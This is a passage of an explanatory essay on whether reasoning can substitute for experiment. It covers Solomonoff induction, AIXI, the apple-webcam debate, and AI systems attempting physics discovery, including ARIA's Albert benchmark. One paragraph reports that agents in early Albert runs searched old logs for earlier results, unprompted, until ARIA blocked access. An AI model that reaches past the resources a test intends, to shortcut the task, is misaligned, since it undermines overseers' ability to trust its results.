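The last two rows differ mainly in how large the effect is compared with the possible bias in the data. A hidden factor would have to be more than eight times as common among Southwark and Vauxhall's customers to explain their higher death rate. But an ad with a 5% lift will appear to have a 24% lift if the people who see it were already about 18% more likely to buy. Many important questions in medicine and business are about effects this small.

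So the claim that only controlled experiments can expose errors is false in general, but it is close to true for small effects of choices. Even for those effects, a better reasoner would avoid immortal time bias, run placebo tests and recognize natural experiments. But it could not easily find out how much to trust its own adjustments. LaLonde, and Gordon and colleagues, learned how far off their adjustments were only because someone had already run the trials.

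## Whether an ideal reasoner could infer the laws of nature from a few images

The analysts who misjudged job training and advertising were people with ordinary statistical tools. Step 5 of the argument covers every level of intelligence, so a fair test of it needs a reasoner without those limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made a famous claim about such a reasoner in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*.

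In the story, stars across the galaxy flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth. The pattern is a picture of another universe, about 4.2 million bits in size, and a new picture arrives every ten years. Humans, whose average IQ is 140, analyze each picture while they wait for the next. Two main theories remain after the first picture. One treats it as a projection of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The second picture fits only the five-dimensional theory. The third forces a major revision of the physics, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. Some physicists look only at the first 32 rows of a picture and then check their equations against the other 224, a control against fitting a theory to accidents that requires no intervention.

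Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information their senses give them. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, and might even guess it from one frame that showed a bent blade of grass.

Three frames are the fewest that can show an acceleration, because two frames give only one speed and a third is needed to show that the speed has changed. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped from rest at the first frame has fallen about 5 mm by the second and 22 mm by the third. A fourth frame would be needed to check that the acceleration is steady.

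The claim could mean that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses the superintelligence was considering or, more strongly, that the frames would give it good reason to believe the theory. Yudkowsky's words favor the weaker reading, since he calls the theory "still a hypothesis under direct consideration" and allows that Newton's might rank higher. titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, attacks something closer to the stronger reading. titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the right equations, so the superintelligence would also need the frames to support them.

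### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard of perfect reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It is a method for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, and any digital video is such a sequence.

1. Choose a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program.
2. Treat every possible program for that machine as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from.
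3. Give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Cross out every program whose output conflicts with the data so far.
5. Predict the next bit by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

The total weight of the programs that print a sequence beginning with *x* is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\ \text{prints}\ x\ldots}2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

Crossing programs out is Bayes' rule in its simplest form, because each program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0.

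Suppose the data so far are ten 0s and only two programs matter. One is 10 bits long and prints 0s forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints ten 0s, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or 97%, that the next bit is 0.

The method can't fail because nobody thought of the right hypothesis, since every computable hypothesis is on the list from the start. It also comes with a guarantee. Suppose the true sequence is the output of a program *K* bits long, and let *p*<sub>t</sub> be the probability the method gave to the bit that actually came at step *t*. The true program never gets crossed out, so its weight sets a floor:

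$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n\ \ge\ 2^{-K}$$

Each time the method gives the true bit a probability of one-half or less, the product at least halves. That can happen at most *K* times, so the method makes at most *K* wrong guesses, however long the sequence. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − *p* is never more than −ln *p*, gives a limit on the total error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t)\le K\ln 2$$

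*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) also gives a version for random sources. In this version, the expected total squared error is less than *K* ln 2 plus a constant, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities.

This remarkable result concerns only prediction of the incoming data. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a sequence that repeats one complicated picture of about a million bits. The method may make up to a million mistakes, nearly all of them during the first copy. It could predict the later copies by repeating the first, without any account of what the picture shows.

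Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how a perfect predictor can go wrong when it starts to act. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A system that watches the expert learns, correctly, that a prize follows whenever someone opens a box. If it then picks a box itself and treats its own choice like the expert's, it will be certain of a prize, although its chance is one-half. In the notation for seeing and doing,

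$$P(\text{prize}\mid\text{opens box 1})=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(\text{opens box 1}))=\tfrac12$$

The system had made no errors in predicting what would follow the expert's choices, so no bound on those errors could have revealed the problem. Ortega and colleagues fix the problem by having the system treat its own actions as interventions, but predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowledge of the causal structure.

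### Why no real machine is this reasoner

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because it would have to determine what infinitely many programs will print, including programs that run forever and print nothing. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why no computable method can replace it, using an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence of bits that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the computer calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and adds the bit with the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal.

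So every machine, however intelligent, has some computable pattern that it can't detect, though another machine could easily learn that pattern. This doesn't show that the laws of physics are such a pattern.

The choice of universal machine matters more for a short video. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with the string of 0s. On a machine with ordinary instructions, "print 0s forever" is the shorter program. On a "gruesome" machine, named after Goodman's "grue", a program that prints 0s and then switches to 1s is shorter. The method therefore predicts a 0 on the first machine and a 1 on the second, although it is applied correctly on both.

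Defenders reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines adds only a constant to the bound, and predictions from different machines converge. Neth objects that computable approximations of the method do not always converge, so defenders can't claim both that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering and that real systems can approximate the ideal. In any case, three frames are very little data, and Sterkenburg notes that switching machines can change the probability of a given sequence by any factor.

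Rathmanner and Hutter suggest measuring programs in a computer's basic assembly language, so that anything hidden in a rigged language would have to be written out. But this assumes that assembly language is neutral. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe one attempt to find a natural machine by calculating how easily machines can simulate each other. The attempt failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

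### An ideal agent that never experiments

Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict what would follow each possible action, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It has unlimited computing power and can intervene at any time, yet with a bad enough prior it never tries anything new.

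To see why, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent starts out giving odds of 10 to 1 that any departure from a certain routine will bring a reward of 0 forever. The routine earns 1/3 on average. The agent expects at most 1/11 from departing, because it sees a 10 in 11 chance that departing would earn nothing. So it keeps to the routine, even if departing would in fact bring the highest possible reward. While it does so, everything it observes is equally likely whether or not departing would bring 0 forever, so the odds stay at 10 to 1.

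Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent has to guess bits, and the routine gets every third one right. Tossing a coin would do better, but the ideal agent never learns this. It does learn to predict the results of its own actions, and the prediction guarantees cover only that.

These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter regard the machines that produce them as unnatural. They show that perfect reasoning does not always correct a false belief, even one that a single experiment would expose, and that an agent's assumptions can keep it from running that experiment.

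The usual remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. But one agent that Leike and Hutter discuss is guaranteed to learn to act well on average over time only because it takes actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

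### Gravity through a webcam

Titotal examines the frames rather than an ideal reasoner's prior. To support Newton's law of gravitation, the frames would have to show not just that an apple speeds up, but that masses attract each other and that the attraction weakens with distance. The table gives the size of each effect for 0.1 kg apples over the first three frames, a fifteenth of a second.

| Effect | Size after three frames |
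|---|---|
| The apple falls | 22 mm |
| The Earth's pull weakens with height | About 7 nanometers' difference between two apples released a meter apart in height |
| General relativity differs from Newton's theory | At most about 0.015 nanometers |
| Two apples half a meter apart attract each other | Each moves about 0.00006 nanometers |

If the picture is a meter wide and has 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers a million nanometers. Only the fall is visible.

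titotal makes the point about the two apples with figures that need correcting. They attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, so each accelerates at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², about ten times titotal's figure. Left alone in a vacuum, they would take about 30 hours to meet, not five days. The conclusion survives, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, seven billion times as hard.

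Watching more apples wouldn't necessarily help. Two apples side by side change the flow of air between them, which may push them slightly together every time. That would be a systematic error in the same direction as the gravity between them.

Henry Cavendish solved this problem in 1798. He hung a wooden rod from a thin wire, with a lead ball of about 0.7 kg at each end, and placed a lead ball of about 158 kg near each small one. Each large ball pulled its neighbor with about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ newtons, more than 50,000 times the force between the apples, and the ends of the rod moved by a few millimeters. To keep out drafts, he enclosed the apparatus and watched it through telescopes from outside the room. He also moved the large balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the pull. This was a controlled experiment, and titotal writes that nobody could do one like it by accident.

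Several other theories fit the frames. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything equally, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. The explanation that masses attract requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, so titotal thinks a preference for simplicity would count against it.

The spaceship explanation is particularly hard to rule out, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that nobody in a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well think of this idea when it saw the apple fall, which supports the weak reading. But by the same principle, the falling apple can't show whether the cause is gravity or an accelerating spaceship.

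The blade of grass adds little information. Its bend depends on its weight and on its stiffness, which comes from structures inside its cells. The picture shows neither the weight nor the stiffness, since a heavy, stiff blade can look exactly like a light, floppy one.

### How people confirmed general relativity

The early evidence for general relativity came from Mercury's orbit and the eclipse photographs of 1919. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, Mercury's orbit still turned 43 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicted. (titotal gives 38, which was Le Verrier's estimate in 1859.) Einstein's theory accounted for the difference without any adjustment.

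The eclipse photographs tested general relativity's prediction that the sun bends starlight grazing its edge by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's theory gives if gravity acts on light as it does on matter. Even at the sun's edge, the shift would be less than a hundredth of a pixel in a picture from a webcam with a 60-degree view and 1,000 pixels across, because each pixel covers 216 arcseconds. Yet some defenders of Yudkowsky's claim have suggested that any picture of the night sky would reveal such bending.

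None of this evidence came from a controlled experiment on gravity. The three frames are insufficient because they contain the wrong data. In this case, anyone with a telescope and enough patience could have collected the data needed.

### Light, shadow and simplicity

In the debate after titotal's post, several people replied that the apple's fall is the least informative part of the video. Shadows show where the light comes from, highlights show the apple's shape, and water drops on its skin bend the light passing through them. A superintelligence might work out the laws of electromagnetism from these effects, and then relativity from those laws. Einstein's own path to relativity began with electromagnetism and the constant speed of light.

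A webcam records very little about light, however. It reduces each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Many different mixtures of wavelengths give the same three numbers, and by the data-processing inequality no amount of calculation can recover which mixture it was. Einstein also had equations that physicists had built on decades of laboratory work with magnets and currents. (A language model that found relativity by reading old physics books would have the same advantage.)

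titotal's two pictures had a further weakness, which titotal revealed only at the end. Both were computer-generated, the apple from an animation and the grass from a graphics project, and neither program contained Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. Anyone who had inferred general relativity from them would have been reasoning from images that the theory had no part in producing.

Defenders answered the claim that fake pictures carry no information about real physics by noting that somebody had to make the pictures. A full explanation must therefore include a world with programmers, computers and real apples to copy, and the laws of that world might still be the simplest place to start. This is a fair reply, but it makes the reasoning much longer, and the motion of the animated apple reflects only the animator's choices.

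Their most interesting reply is that Einstein's equations look hard to people but are short once someone has the mathematics of curved space. A mind that found this mathematics as familiar as flat geometry might consider general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. titotal doubts this and points out that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use neither theory, because a constant downward acceleration would be enough.

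The defenders correctly reply that a program that is easy to run is different from a law that is easy to state, and that Solomonoff's method counts only length, not running time. But a constant acceleration is also short to state.

### The cost of connecting laws to pixels

The laws of physics don't describe pixels, so a hypothesis that predicts a video also needs bridge rules that link the laws to the data. These rules specify where in the universe the camera is and how it turns light into numbers. Critics of the simplicity argument say that the bridge rules take more bits than the laws, so a short law might not make a short hypothesis.

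Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why a theory must include the bridge rules. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces a string that contains every possible video. A very short program can print this string, but the program is useless as a theory because specifying where a particular video begins takes about as many bits as the video itself.

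Hutter also estimates that a simple program for the known laws of physics might take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps a tenth of that with clever coding. He estimates that locating one person takes only about 111 bits: 75 to pick out the sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one human being. Specifying a camera's position anywhere in the visible universe to the nearest millimeter, and the time to a hundredth of a second, would take only about 360 bits.

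So the critics are probably wrong if they mean the camera's location, but they may be right about the rest. Hutter's 111 bits leave out the observer's powers of perception, which for a webcam means the lens, the color filters and the file format, and random events, such as the ones that gave this apple its particular spots.

Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, many times the length of the laws, so the amount of data is not the obstacle. But a hypothesis gains on its rivals only by predicting pixels better than they do. Suppose that a full physical theory with its bridge rules is 20,000 bits longer than a crude rule that a red patch moves down the screen faster and faster. If the theory predicts the pixels better by 10 bits a frame, it is still 19,970 bits behind after three frames, and the odds against it are 2<sup>19,970</sup> to 1. At that rate,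 it would catch up after 2,000 frames, a little over a minute of video.

titotal doubts that it would, because a later frame of the same scene adds little to the earlier ones. Better light or a more varied scene might keep the gains coming, so a long video could well reveal some deep physics. The 20,000 and the 10 are invented, though, and none of the people in the debate worked out the real figures.

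### Which reading survives

The weak reading is trivially true of the ideal reasoner. Solomonoff's method gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including general relativity in a form a computer can simulate, before the first frame of the apple arrives. A real superintelligence couldn't hold every hypothesis in mind, but it might well think of curved space while playing with geometry, as Riemann did decades before Einstein needed it.

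Yudkowsky presumably means that three frames would make general relativity stand out from other hypotheses. This is possible, but it depends on the choice of universal machine and on bit counts that nobody has established.

The strong reading fails because Newton's theory and Einstein's predict positions for a falling apple that differ by less than the width of an atom. They therefore predict the same pixels, and the frames don't change the odds between them. If general relativity takes 20 bits more to write down on the chosen machine, the odds are about a million to one in favor of Newton's theory, both before and after the reasoner sees the frames. If it takes 20 bits fewer, the same odds favor general relativity, but that confidence comes entirely from the prior.

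More intelligence wouldn't change those odds, and in that respect step 5 holds even for a perfect reasoner. The reasoner lacks data on which the two theories disagree, but such data need not come from an experiment. If it had been given astronomers' records of Mercury instead of the apple, it might have decided between the theories without experimenting.

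## What AI systems have shown when asked to discover natural laws

A machine that saw only a falling apple would lack the data to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, but physicists had access to better data well before Einstein finished general relativity in 1915. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it would come up with general relativity.

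Those libraries were full of experimental results. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had run a controlled experiment comparing the speed of light in different directions and found no difference. Loránd Eötvös had run controlled experiments comparing different materials and found that an object's weight is always proportional to its inertia, its resistance to acceleration. If a model passed the test, that would show that the theory could be found without further experiments, but the model would still have relied on the old ones.

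The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it sounds. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) traces general relativity to 1907, when Einstein realized that a person falling off a roof feels no gravity. From this he concluded that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, an idea he soon published and used in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. A library that runs up to 1911 therefore already contains the central idea of general relativity, though not the equations, which took Einstein four more years.

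Michael Hla used earlier cutoff dates in a project called Machina Mirabilis, which trained small language models on text from before 1900 and from before 1905, before Einstein had published anything on relativity. When Hla described famous experiments to the models, they sometimes produced an apt statement, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but they did not work out a theory.

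Later knowledge is hard to keep out of such a test. Digital libraries often hold old books in later editions, with modern prefaces and footnotes. The people who write the prompts can also give hints, because they know which of the many puzzles of 1900 turned out to matter. Leaks like these can only help the model, so they cast doubt on a success but not on a failure.

Current models seem to benefit from having seen the answers in their training data. *InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents on research tasks drawn from 30 published papers. All but one of the models did worse on papers that came out after their training data ended, so part of their success on the older papers was probably memory. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI systems by whether they can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Their test would also have to account for what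 the systems remember from training.

### Whether a language model can make the jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail because he thinks they can make only some kinds of inference. Using Newton's law to work out how hard Neptune pulls on Uranus is *deduction*. Finding Kepler's laws in tables of planetary positions is *induction*. Guessing that an unseen planet is pulling Uranus off course is *abduction*, which invents a cause for a surprising fact. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he also accepts that they can do ordinary abduction, as when a doctor picks the most likely disease for a set of symptoms. But he denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

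He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory left almost no errors to correct. It predicted nearly everything astronomers saw, and they attributed the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, to Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had little to gain from a new theory of space and time, and would probably have proposed Vulcan too. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, he argues, because its premises have to come from somewhere else.

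Einstein got his premises by imagining physical sensations. In an elevator that accelerates through empty space, the floor rushes up to meet anything the passenger drops, and to the passenger this looks and feels exactly like falling. Zahavy concludes that a system trained on text, with no experience of falling, is "structurally incapable" of arriving at such premises. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds where they could try actions such as cutting the elevator's cable.

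However, Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. If Zahavy is right, a model could pass Hassabis's test without making the jump itself, because the jump would already be in the texts it was trained on.

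Zahavy's claim that there was nothing to correct is also open to question. By his figures, experiments had shown that weight is proportional to inertia to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory accepts this fact without explaining it. A reasoner that disliked unexplained coincidences might have started from this fact, even without a body. Zahavy answers that curved space makes a theory more complicated before it makes it simpler, so a system that prefers simple theories would have patched Newton's. That is a good objection to a system that takes only small steps, but not to one that can compare finished theories.

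*Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) offers a counterexample to the claim that a body is necessary. In July 2026 a researcher showed the model Claude Fable 5 a diagram from a theory about the lasting traces of gravitational waves, and told it to search the web for similar-looking images and see whether their sources could improve the theory. The model proposed a mathematical equivalence with another field that nobody had pointed it to. The algebra has held up so far, but this is a single case and nobody has independently replicated it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Google's Co-Scientist system has generated hypotheses and that laboratories later confirmed selected predictions from them, which leaves open how many of the hypotheses were wrong.

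Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, don't think that AI lacks creativity, and they cite its recent results in mathematics as evidence. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

- A new solution or capability, such as predicting how a protein folds. AI has made many of these.
- A new equation or law, such as Kepler's laws. AI has made some of these, including a formula for how dark matter is concentrated.
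- A new principle or mathematical framework, such as calculus or general relativity. As of July 2026 they knew of no AI discovery of this kind.

One view is that new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which are worth years of work. Top physicists have an intuition for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. The physicist Suvrat Raju calls the missing ability "scientific taste", according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*.

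Having an idea is different from finding out whether it is true. Einstein's idea of 1907 led first to a false theory, which he published with Grossmann in 1913. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation, and he had found a flaw in his argument that no other theory was possible. He rejected the theory using calculation and decades-old astronomical records, without a new experiment. A machine could in principle do the same, provided that the records contain evidence that contradicts its false theory.

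*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) studies what language models can discover without controlled experiments. The paper places discoveries on a "frontier" of conjectures, which the training data make more plausible than noise without settling whether they are true. It proves a limit on how many true conjectures a model can be expected to produce for each false one. For example, if the data make 1,000 conjectures look equally promising and only 50 are true, a model that proposes 100 of them would, on average, be right about 5 and wrong about 95. More reasoning may rule out some conjectures by exposing contradictions, but it can't identify the true ones among those that are consistent and fit the data equally well.

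### A theory that existing data cannot test

Some discoveries in physics need no new data because they follow from a theory physicists already accept. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes one. Four physicists were studying certain interactions of gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an unreleased OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand. Experiments could show that the theory of gluons is wrong, but the answer would still follow from the theory.

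A preprint from November 2026 attempts a much more ambitious task, combining general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and the other forces. Physicists have been trying to do this for about a century. The usual approach applies quantum theory to small ripples in a fixed spacetime, but at high energies the calculations give infinite answers. The preprint, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), proposes a different approach. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, developed it over several months with the model GPT-6 Astra.

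Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region between light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later one. The method first solves Einstein's equations on the boundary of this region, which leaves fewer independent quantities, and only then turns those quantities into quantum ones. As a check, Chandrasekaran calculates how likely two gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, are to appear and vanish again. The answer is finite, whereas the usual method gives infinity. The theory also reproduces the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, a known correction to that formula, and Einstein's equations at low energies.

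Einstein's equations have passed many tests, so recovering them matters, but every serious rival theory also aims to do so. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, so agreement with the standard formula shows only that two calculations match. The theory should differ most from general relativity at energies about a million billion times those in the largest particle collider.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Chandrasekaran, while the mathematician Peter Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that it contains work that would once have taken years.

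Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London who works on a rival theory, argues in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the preprint "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". One of his objections is that general relativity does not determine its own quantum version. The order in which two quantities are multiplied makes no difference in classical physics but does in quantum physics, so anyone who turns a classical theory into a quantum one has to choose an order, and different choices give different theories. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a critic also objected that the preprint assumes a basic symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, without proving that any consistent theory satisfies all the axioms.

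Calculation can settle that kind of objection, and AI can help. Oppenheim had the model Claude go through the paper, and it listed more than ten problems. No proof checker has verified the argument, though, and according to Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica*, the preprint itself describes one step as only heuristic. Chandrasekaran agrees that people still have to judge such work. In a talk covered by Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), he said that the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions, while AI agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments.

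Even if every mathematical objection has an answer, physicists would have a consistent theory of gravity in empty space without knowing whether it was true, because the preprint predicts nothing that anyone can currently measure. Five days before it appeared, the physicist Hontas Farmer argued in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that physicists already have several frameworks for quantum gravity but lack the evidence to choose between them, so another candidate from an AI "still has to face data nobody has taken yet". Einstein, by contrast, could check his theory against a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that was already on record. The new data on quantum gravity might come from a telescope rather than a controlled experiment, but more thought about existing data cannot replace them.

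### Five invented worlds

ARIA, a British agency that funds research, tested what happens when a model can ask for new measurements instead of working only from a library. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, which explores five simulated worlds based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so a model can't recite the answers from its training data. ARIA has kept the details secret to keep them out of future training data.

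Albert divides the work among several copies of a language model:

1. An Explorer uses the instruments to gather first observations. Each world has between three and six instruments.
2. A Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it.
3. A Director picks the most useful hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
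4. A Technician runs the chosen experiment, and the Theorist starts again with the new results.

A fifth copy condenses the notes when they get too long. After 24 hours the Director has to submit the best theory so far. These were the scores of the two newest models that ARIA tested:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
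| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in each | No more than 3 of 5 in each |

Models can run experiments to discover laws that appear in no book. Their scores rose a great deal in the six months before the June 2026 test, and companies have since released stronger models.

Two features of the scoring make Albert look more reliable than it may be. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. Suppose that an agent has a 40% chance of finding every rule in a run and otherwise finds none. Its average score is 40%, but its chance of at least one perfect run in three is

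$$1-0.6^3=78\%$$

A scientist who doesn't already know the rules can't tell which of the three runs was the good one.

ARIA also did not penalize wrong rules. An agent that submitted the 5 true rules along with 45 false ones would get full marks. The benchmark is therefore a much better measure of how well an agent finds true ideas than of how well it rejects false ones. Subtracting points for false rules would be an easy fix, since the true rules are known.

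The scores also don't show how much the agents gained from experimenting, because all of them could do it. To measure this, ARIA could add two more agents, a reader and a watcher. The reader would get the complete log of another agent's experiments but couldn't run any, and the watcher would get only readings from a world that nobody had disturbed. If the reader did better than the watcher, the difference would come from the interventions. If the agent that ran the experiments did better still, it would have gained something by choosing them itself.

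In early runs, when old logs were visible, some agents sometimes searched them, unprompted, for the results of previous attempts instead of experimenting. ARIA calls this reasonable, because old logs are useful evidence, but it had to block access to keep the runs independent. An agent with good logs may not need to run experiments, but only because another agent has already run them.

AI systems have also begun to run experiments on real matter. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes an example from the group of Logan Wright, a physicist at Yale, where Claude shapes laser pulses, fires them at rubidium atoms and collects the data. It can do in one night what would take a person a week. Real equipment can have faults like OPERA's loose cable, which appear in a simulated instrument only if someone programs them in. ARIA warns that its results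 come from virtual worlds and don't measure discovery in a real laboratory.

### Mistakes that machine experimenters make

Von Osten had plenty of chances to test his horse and still kept a false belief. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a game that psychologists use with children to test whether language models make similar mistakes. A machine lights up when the right objects are put on it, and the player can try different combinations. The models did well when any one of the right objects was enough to turn on the light, but much worse when it took two together. Adults show a similar pattern.

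This mistake is easy to make even with careful experiments. Suppose that the light needs both a cube and a ball. A player who follows the standard advice to change one thing at a time will try each object alone, never see the light turn on, and perhaps conclude that neither object has any effect. The error comes from a built-in assumption that causes work separately. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced it by having the model generate many hypotheses and eliminate those that the results ruled out. The models they tested are now old, but the remedy doesn't depend on a particular model.

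Albert's design includes part of this remedy, because the Theorist has to propose several hypotheses at once. But the design doesn't require a control for each experiment, and no copy of the model is assigned to challenge the theory before the Director submits it, the way the second group of researchers challenged the puppet show for babies.

An experimenter also has to judge results fairly, and language models used as judges tend to favor their own output. A supervisor could blind the judge by hiding who wrote each text, but the model might still favor writing that resembles its own.

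Other mistakes have no close human equivalent. ARIA tried letting Albert write its own programs and carry advice from one run to the next. This helped surprisingly little on average, and in some runs the agent got stuck debugging an overcomplicated program or followed advice that no longer applied. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) mentions an independent evaluation of an earlier system, Sakana's AI Scientist, in which 42% of the experiments failed because of coding errors. A missing control is harder to notice than a crash, because the experiment still runs and can leave a false conclusion in place.

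Machines also produce results faster than people can check them. Sky News Arabia describes a researcher who asked ChatGPT and Claude to suggest ideas in high-energy physics, choose one and write a paper about it together. The models produced a draft within hours, which people then spent weeks verifying. If AI systems also do the checking, their tendency to favor their own work becomes a more serious problem.

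### What a failure shows about better models

A model's recorded failure may be due to a fault in the test or its grading, so it should be checked before anyone draws conclusions from it. The News International reports that physicists from Yale and elsewhere reexamined 250 answers that had been marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors by the model. The tests had ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers, and graders had marked right answers wrong. On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94%, although the higher figure covers only the 54 problems that the physicists kept and counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts was right. Sky News Arabia describes a separate test of 50 unpublished problems, of which an OpenAI model solved 49. When the model disagreed with the experts, the experts sometimes found that the error was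 in their own solution.

When a model really does fail, it may reason too poorly or its data may not contain the answer. If poor reasoning is the cause, we can infer little about better models. Hla's models were far too small to show whether a large one could find relativity in the same books. Poor reasoning is probably also why no model found some of the rules in ARIA's worlds, because ARIA describes those worlds as completely observable. A stronger model may well find those rules with the same instruments.

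A failure for lack of data is different, because every reasoner with the same data would face it. Showing that data was the problem requires ruling out poor reasoning, for example by proving that two theories predict the same observations. A positive control can also help locate the fault, as it did when Vafa and colleagues checked that their formula search could find Newton's law.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest comparing where AI systems succeed and where they fail. If the systems can discover simple laws in artificial worlds, or rediscover relativity from old books, but produce nothing comparable in today's physics, the obstacle may lie in physics itself. The remaining laws may be too complicated to find or impossible to test at present. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because an artificial world always has laws that someone put there, while nobody knows whether the real world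 has another simple law to find.

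## How far calculation and better planning can reduce the number of experiments

An observer whose data don't contain the answer has to get more data, but a better reasoner might need far fewer experiments than people do. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an answer on AISafety.info, argues that theory and experiment can partly replace each other. People rarely learn everything they could from an experiment, so the number of experiments they ran to make a discovery is a poor guide to how many it required.

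Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, is more skeptical in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age just by reading every existing paper. The missing experiments take "calendar time", because thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. Kelly still expects AI to speed up science, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much faster it can go.

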